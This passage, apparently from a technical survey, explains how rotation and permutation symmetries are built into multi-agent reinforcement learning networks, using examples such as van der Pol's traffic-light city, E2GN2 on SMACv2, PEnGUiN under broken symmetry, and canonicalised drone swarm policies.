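Van der Pol and colleagues use the running example of a small city with four crossings arranged in a square. An agent at each crossing gives a green light either to the north-south road or to the east-west road. Suppose a line of cars is waiting at the lower-left crossing to drive north. If the lower-left and upper-left lights are both green for north-south traffic, the cars pass through both crossings without stopping.

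If we rotate the whole city a quarter turn clockwise, the column of vehicles waits at the upper-left crossing, drives east and again passes two green lights. The table shows which road has a green light in each version of the city. In the table's last column, each crossing rotates but stays in the same position.

| Light | Original | Whole city turned | Each crossing turned in place |
|---|---|---|---|
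| Lower left | north-south | north-south | east-west |
| Upper left | north-south | east-west | east-west |
| Upper right | east-west | east-west | north-south |
| Lower right | east-west | north-south | north-south |

When the whole city rotates 90 degrees clockwise, the lower-left light's observation moves to the upper-left light, the image in that observation rotates, and the right action changes from north-south to east-west. All three changes are necessary. If the observation and action moved to the upper-left light without rotating, the cars would drive north and leave the city after one crossing instead of two.

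Turning each crossing in place is not a symmetry. The column would wait at the lower left and drive east, and the lower-right light would stop it. A network in which each agent's policy is equivariant to rotations of its own view, with no link to the others, therefore enforces a symmetry that the task doesn't have.

Rotation affects the drones and the traffic lights differently because a drone's position is part of its state. A quarter turn counterclockwise moves the earlier drones from (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4) to (0,0), (0,4) and (−4,0), and the landmarks turn too. The best joint action changes from (east, north, south) to (north, west, east), so each drone keeps its role and only the directions change. A traffic light cannot move, so the rotation reassigns its role to another light.

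### Splitting a rotation among the agents

A central controller could apply the rotation to the whole state, but a single traffic light does not have the whole state. The solution of van der Pol and colleagues, which they call a multi-agent MDP homomorphic network, is to split a global rotation g into parts that the agents can handle locally:

g·s = ( P[ g·sᵢ ], P'[ g·eᵢⱼ ] ).

Here sᵢ is agent i's local state and eᵢⱼ = xᵢ − xⱼ is the difference between the positions of two connected agents. The rotation turns each local state and each difference vector, P reassigns the local states to agents, and P' reassigns the difference vectors to connections. The lower-left light has neighbours to the north and east. After the turn, the upper-left light takes over its role, with neighbours to the east and south.

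The network is a message-passing network, so it already handles the reassignment for any numbering of the agents. What remains is to make each agent's computation respond correctly when its observation and its difference vectors turn together. Each agent's vector f has four channels, one per quarter turn, and a rotation of the scene shifts the channels by one place. If L is this shift and R the rotation, the parts of the network must satisfy:

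1. encoder: φ_e(R sᵢ) = L φ_e(sᵢ)
2. message: φ_m(R eᵢⱼ, L fⱼ) = L φ_m(eᵢⱼ, fⱼ)
3. update: φ_u(L fᵢ, L mᵢ) = L φ_u(fᵢ, mᵢ), where mᵢ is the sum of the messages to agent i
4. policy: π(L fᵢ) = K π(fᵢ), where K reorders the agent's actions.

The sum in step 3 preserves the rule because shifting every message shifts their total. For the traffic lights, K swaps the two actions after a quarter turn and leaves them unchanged after a half turn. For drones on a grid, K cycles the four compass moves and leaves "stand still" unchanged.

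These constraints restrict the weights. Take a single layer that turns a difference vector e = (x, y) into four channels. An ordinary layer has a free 4 × 2 matrix W with eight weights. The constraint L W = W R leaves only two of them free, a and b, and the rows of W must be

(a, b), (−b, a), (−a, −b), (b, −a).

With a = 2 and b = 1, the vector (1, 0) gives the channels (2, −1, −2, 1). Rotating the vector to (0, 1) gives (1, 2, −1, −2), which is the same list shifted by one place. Applying ReLU to each channel preserves the shift, so such layers can be stacked.

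For larger layers, van der Pol and colleagues use the Symmetrizer. Before training, it projects weight matrices onto the subspace that satisfies the constraint and finds a basis for that subspace. Training then adjusts only the coefficients of the basis matrices, so the network stays exactly equivariant throughout training. They make the image encoder equivariant by applying each filter in four orientations, so turning the image only changes which orientation responds.

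### What rotation adds to an order-free network

Van der Pol and colleagues compared their network with an ordinary message-passing network that had the same two rounds of messages, about as many weights and only permutation symmetry, so the difference between the two measures what rotation symmetry adds. Two further baselines trained the ordinary network on rotated data, one with a random rotation at each pass through the network and the other with all four rotations of every state. Each method used the best of six learning rates.

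In the first task, three or four drones on a 7 × 7 grid had to trap a poacher who moved at random. One drone had to hover above the poacher while another helped from the side. The team earned 1 for each helper and lost 0.05 per step. The drones could not see each other because their cameras pointed straight down, so they relied on messages from nearby teammates. Over 500,000 steps and 15 runs, the rotation-equivariant network learned good policies in fewer steps than all three baselines, with either team size.

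The second task was to reduce the average waiting time of cars in the city with four traffic lights. About 80 cars entered on eight roads in each episode. Over 20 runs, the equivariant network found an effective policy much faster than the ordinary network, which needed many steps to improve at all. Data augmentation helped only slightly. Van der Pol and colleagues present both sets of results as learning curves, which show the ranking of the methods more clearly than the size of the gain.

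Augmenting the training data with rotations worked poorly, as did augmenting it with shuffled agent lists. But four rotations are few enough to cover completely, so the millions of possible orderings cannot be the whole reason that shuffling failed.

Rotational symmetry may help more with the traffic lights than with the drones because the lights never move. The lower-left light is the only one with neighbours to the north and east. An ordinary network shares its weights among the four lights, but each corner gives it a different kind of input, so what it learns at one corner transfers little to the others. Building in symmetry under quarter turns makes the four corners equivalent. A drone encounters all these positions anyway as it flies.

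To keep the number of weights equal, van der Pol and colleagues gave the equivariant layers half as many features as the baseline layers, each with four channels. The equivariant hidden layers therefore held twice as many values as the baseline's, which may account for a small part of the gain.

### E2GN2: rotation by any angle

A network cannot keep a separate channel for every possible angle. The equivariant graph neural network (EGNN), introduced by Satorras and colleagues in 2021, avoids this by working with distances and difference vectors. Each agent has a vector uᵢ, which starts as its position, and a list of ordinary features hᵢ, such as its type. One layer computes

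mᵢⱼ = φ_e( hᵢ, hⱼ, |uᵢ − uⱼ|² )
uᵢ' = uᵢ + C Σⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ) φ_u(mᵢⱼ)
hᵢ' = φ_h( hᵢ, Σⱼ mᵢⱼ ),

where φ_u returns a single number and C is a constant. Rotating the scene leaves all distances the same, so the messages m and the features h do not change. The difference vectors rotate, and so does u'. This holds for any angle, for reflections and for any weights. The agent can then take its movement from u and its other decisions from h.

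McClellan, Haghani and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Equivariance*, found that this network explores badly at the start of training. The initial weights are random with mean zero, so φ_u returns values near zero and u' is close to u. The agent's average action is therefore close to its own position. In their example, an agent at (2, 0) draws its horizontal move from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it moves left only about 2% of the time. If it has to take eight steps of 0.25 to the left to reach the origin, it succeeds with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 1/256 for an unbiased agent. In Cooperative Navigation, the agents drifted away from the centre early in training.

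Their correction, E2GN2, multiplies the old vector by a learned number that also starts near zero:

uᵢ' = uᵢ φ_u2(mᵢ) + C Σⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ) φ_u(mᵢⱼ), with mᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ.

The average initial action is now close to zero, and the layer is still equivariant to rotations and reflections. It is no longer equivariant to translations, but that property was unhelpful here. In an EGNN, shifting the whole scene ten units to the right adds ten to each agent's movement, although the correct movement is unchanged.

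In Cooperative Navigation, the EGNN recovered from its poor start because the reward gave constant guidance. In a pursuit task, E2GN2 ended with a much higher reward. For the larger test, SMACv2 with five units on each side, McClellan and colleagues replaced the four compass moves with a continuous movement vector and took the score for attacking an enemy from that enemy's node, much as HPN does. With the Terran race, E2GN2 won 40% of battles after about 1.25 million steps. An ordinary graph network needed 5 million, and an MLP never rose much above 30% in 10 million. With Protoss, E2GN2 reached 40% after 2.5 million steps, and neither of the others reached it in 10 million.

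The teams trained only in battles that began on the left side of the map, and the generalisation test started them elsewhere. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Race | Network | Left (as in training) | Right | All sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | E2GN2 | 57 | 55 | 63 |
| | Graph network | 51 | 11 | 32 |
| | MLP | 33 | 12 | 24 |
| Protoss | E2GN2 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| | Graph network | 50 | 14 | 32 |
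| | MLP | 42 | 17 | 27 |
| Zerg | E2GN2 | 35 | 32 | 29 |
| | Graph network | 40 | 7 | 21 |
| | MLP | 21 | 5 | 12 |

E2GN2 did almost equally well on the right, as its symmetry requires. The ordinary networks had not trained on the right side, and nothing in their design made them treat it like the left. The test favours E2GN2 because the training data leaves out exactly what the symmetry supplies. When training covered all sides, E2GN2 led with Terran by 69% to 45%, a large gap but far from fivefold. With Zerg, the ordinary graph network beat E2GN2 on the side where both had trained.

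Rotation symmetry did not help with changes in team size. When McClellan and colleagues enlarged teams trained on all sides from five units to eight, E2GN2 kept 78%, 60% and 50% of its win rate with Terran, Protoss and Zerg, while the ordinary graph network kept 71%, 54% and 54%. E2GN2 started with higher win rates, but both declined at about the same pace. When teams trained on the left fought there with seven units, the two networks were about level with Terran and Protoss, and the ordinary one was ahead with Zerg, at 32% against 21%.

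### E(3): symmetry in three dimensions

The group E(3) contains all rotations, reflections and translations of three-dimensional space. *E(3)-Equivariant Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2024) extends the theorem of Zinkevich and Balch to such groups and to policies that act on observations. If rewards, transitions and observations all have the group's symmetries, and each agent's observation determines the full state, then some optimal policy has those symmetries too.

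Chen and Zhang's networks treat the agents and landmarks as a cloud of points with features such as velocity and type. On MPE tasks with three and six agents, using an equivariant network only for the critic beat both an MLP critic and the order-free PIC critic, with comparable numbers of weights. Making the actor equivariant too improved the results further in four of the six cases. Policies trained with three agents and then placed in six-agent tasks without retraining performed, on average, close to the level the two baselines reached after 750,000 steps of training with six agents.

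The gain from equivariance grew with the amount of symmetry in the task. Equivariant networks did no better than MLPs in a cart-pole task, where the only symmetry is a half turn. They learned faster with simulated swimmers and did better with robot arms that reach for a target. They also did better with hopping and walking robots, where gravity limits the symmetries to rotations about the vertical axis and movements across the floor. In SMAC, where units can move only in four compass directions and the enemy's behaviour may not be symmetric, the equivariant critic helped on 6h vs 8z but not on 8m vs 9m.

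Chen and Zhang also measured symmetry in networks that do not enforce it. During training on Cooperative Navigation, the actions of ordinary MLP actors rotated more and more closely with the scene. No such trend was apparent on SMAC. Such a measurement could be an easy way to check whether a task has a symmetry before building it into a network.

### When the symmetry holds only in part

Walls, slopes and faulty sensors can break the symmetries of real environments. In *PEnGUiN*, McClellan, Brothers and colleagues (2025) describe several ways a symmetry can fail. It can hold everywhere with a small error, or hold only for some transformations, as with gravity. It can also hold only for some inputs, or fail only in some places, such as a forbidden zone.

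A fully equivariant network makes mistakes when its sensor is biased. In one test, the sensor reports each landmark 0.3 too far to the right. Suppose an agent at the origin observes a landmark at (1, −0.3), so the landmark's true position is (0.7, −0.3). In another episode, the agent observes a landmark at (0.3, 1), so the true position is (0, 1). The second observation is the first after a quarter turn, so an equivariant network has to rotate its movement by a quarter turn too. But a quarter turn of (0.7, −0.3) is (0.3, 0.7), not (0, 1), so the network must be wrong in at least one of the two cases, however long it trains.

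PEnGUiN computes two messages for each pair of agents, an equivariant one from distances and an unconstrained one from raw positions, and blends them with a weight α between 0 and 1. It blends two versions of the vector u the same way. The network is equivalent to E2GN2 when α = 1 and to an ordinary graph network when α = 0. A small network sets α from the agent's position and type, so the blend can vary across the map.

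McClellan and colleagues compared PEnGUiN with equivariant networks and an ordinary graph network on Cooperative Navigation and a pursuit task, over ten runs. The equivariant networks did well under perfect symmetry, but their performance fell sharply with the biased sensor or a penalty for entering the upper-right quarter of the map. The ordinary graph network's performance fell less, but it learned less well in the symmetric version. PEnGUiN did well throughout, and it also did best on two driving tasks, where the edges of the road break the symmetry. In the pursuit task with the penalty zone, α fell in the upper-right quarter and stayed higher elsewhere. Setting α by hand to 0 in the zone and 1 outside it made learning even faster, so it helps to specify where the symmetry fails when the designer knows this.

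*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) uses a different method to find where the symmetry fails, for a single agent. It trains an equivariant model and an unconstrained model to predict the next state. Where their predictions differ most, the symmetry has probably failed, and a gate trained on these cases switches the policy and value function to their unconstrained versions. A likely weakness is that the predictions may also differ where the unconstrained model has had too little data.

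A policy can also benefit from symmetry that the robots lack. Gravity breaks the full rotation symmetry of quadrotor flight, but the task of reaching targets without colliding has no preferred direction. In *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bousias, Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues (2025) build the policy from an equivariant network followed by an ordinary network that converts symmetric commands into ones that suit the real aircraft. They prove that an optimal policy of this form exists, but not that training finds it.

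They make the first network equivariant by *canonicalisation*. Each drone rewrites its observations in its own frame of reference, passes them through any network and rotates the result back. When the whole scene rotates, the frame rotates with it, so the network's input stays the same. *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* applies the same principle to robot swarms. *Hierarchical Equivariant Policy via Frame Transfer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses frames to link two levels of control in a single robot. The high-level policy outputs a coordinate frame, the low-level policy acts within it, and both levels are equivariant.

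Because canonicalisation works with any network, Bousias and colleagues could add symmetry to an existing attention-based policy. The collision rate fell from 16.8% to 4.2%, averaged over eight flight scenarios with eight drones. They suggest that the improvement was largest for collisions because these are rare in training, so a method that learns more from each one has an advantage. They then flew the eight-drone policies in larger swarms in the same room, without retraining. The table shows the percentage of drones that stayed near their targets without colliding.

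| Policy | 16 drones | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 84.6 | 86.6 | 82.8 | 58.9 |
| Attention with rotation symmetry | 99.2 | 96.6 | 93.7 | 83.8 |
| Deep Sets | 97.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 64.9 |
| Graph transformer with rotation symmetry | 98.8 | 98.7 | 97.5 | 84.6 |

The symmetric policies' advantage grew as the room became more crowded, whereas E2GN2's advantage did not grow with team size. Drones in a crowded room meet from every direction, so treating all directions alike helps more.

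Sometimes the symmetry exists only in quantities that the agents do not observe. In *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems*, Bou Chaaya and Bennis (2026) study roadside radio stations around a crossing, each of which aims a beam at passing vehicles. If the traffic is rotated by a quarter turn, each station's best beam, suitably reordered, becomes the best beam for the next station. But the stations observe camera images and radio measurements, which do not rotate in any simple way. Each station therefore first learns to estimate the vehicles' positions, with an average error of 1.44 metres, then passes the estimates to a network like that of van der Pol and colleagues. Bou Chaaya and Bennis report gains of more than 50% over standard training.

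They also bound the effect of imperfect symmetry. The bound resembles the earlier estimate for agents that are only roughly alike, but adds a term for changes in the transitions. If rotating the scene changes the reward by at most ε_R and the expected value of the next state by at most ε_T, the optimal values of a state and its rotated copy differ by at most (ε_R + γε_T)/(1 − γ). This directly limits only how asymmetric the optimal values are, although they interpret it as a limit on how much an equivariant policy loses.

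### Permutations and rotations compared

Four interchangeable drones can be numbered in 4! = 24 ways, and a square grid has four rotations. Renumbering and rotation are independent, so where both symmetries hold, a typical state has 24 × 4 = 96 equivalent versions. A network with shared weights that ignores the drones' order already treats the 24 numberings as equivalent, so adding rotations can reduce the number of distinct states by at most a further factor of 4.

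The bound of Mazouz and colleagues, which divides by the size of the group, fits rotations better than permutations. A quarter turn leaves a scene unchanged only if the scene is itself symmetric, which is rare.

Full rotation symmetry reduces what a policy must learn by only a finite amount, even though there are infinitely many rotations, because policies usually respond similarly to scenes that differ by a degree or two. If a policy needs to distinguish directions only to within 10 degrees, full rotation symmetry merges at most 36 versions of each scene.

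| | Permutations | Quarter turns | Rotations by any angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements for 4 agents | 24 | 4 | infinite |
| Elements for 10 agents | 3,628,800 | 4 | infinite |
| What the designer must know | which inputs describe which agent, and its type | how each input and action turns, and around which point | the same, with movement as a vector |
| Cost of enforcing it | little, since pooling replaces separate weights | 4 times the multiplications for the same number of weights | small extra networks for the vectors |
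| What breaks it | unlabelled differences between agents | walls, wind, biased sensors | these, and moves limited to a grid |

The computation needed to handle quarter turns depends on the number of channels. Doubling the width of each hidden layer quadruples the multiplications between two layers, and in general computation grows in proportion to the number of rotations. Van der Pol and colleagues warn that large symmetry groups would need infeasible computing resources. The EGNN family avoids this growth, but PEnGUiN computes two messages for every one that E2GN2 computes.

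Permutation and rotation symmetry break for different reasons. Units in a mixed StarCraft squad are no longer freely interchangeable, but rotation symmetry still holds because each unit's best move turns with the scene. E2GN2 takes the unit type as an ordinary feature, as a permutation-invariant network would. Walls limit rotation symmetry but leave drones interchangeable, since every drone meets the same walls. A square room keeps only quarter turns and reflections, and an oblong room keeps only half turns and reflections. Reflection symmetry can break while rotation symmetry holds, as in a city that drives on the right, whose mirror image drives on the left.

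Adding the missing information to the input makes equivariance correct again, but may not reduce the experience needed for training. If the wind always blows from the west, a drone's best heading does not rotate with the scene. Equivariance holds again if the network receives the wind as a vector that rotates too. But the rotated scenes then have wind from the south or east, which never occurs, so no experience carries over. The added input helps only if the wind direction varies. McClellan and colleagues name wind as a cause of asymmetry but did not test it.

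### More symmetry, more ties

A larger symmetry group also forces more agents to act alike. Suppose four drones hover at the corners of a square and exactly one should go to a landmark at the centre. An order-free policy can learn to send the drone in the north-east corner, because the four positions differ. If the policy is also equivariant to quarter turns, either all four drones fly to the centre or none do, because turning the scene and renumbering the drones gives back the same state. Random ranks or IDs break this tie as they break the others.

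Other-Play, a training method that Hu, Lerer and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses symmetry to deal with the conventions that such ties produce. Van der Pol and colleagues note that it is meant for coordinating with unfamiliar partners, while their own work uses symmetry to save data. Other-Play scores a policy by its average return with a partner whose actions are relabelled by a random symmetry of the game. In the earlier game with three actions, swapping the first two is a symmetry, so an agent that always chooses the first action is paired half the time with a partner that chooses the second. Other-Play therefore favours the third action, which is safe with every partner.
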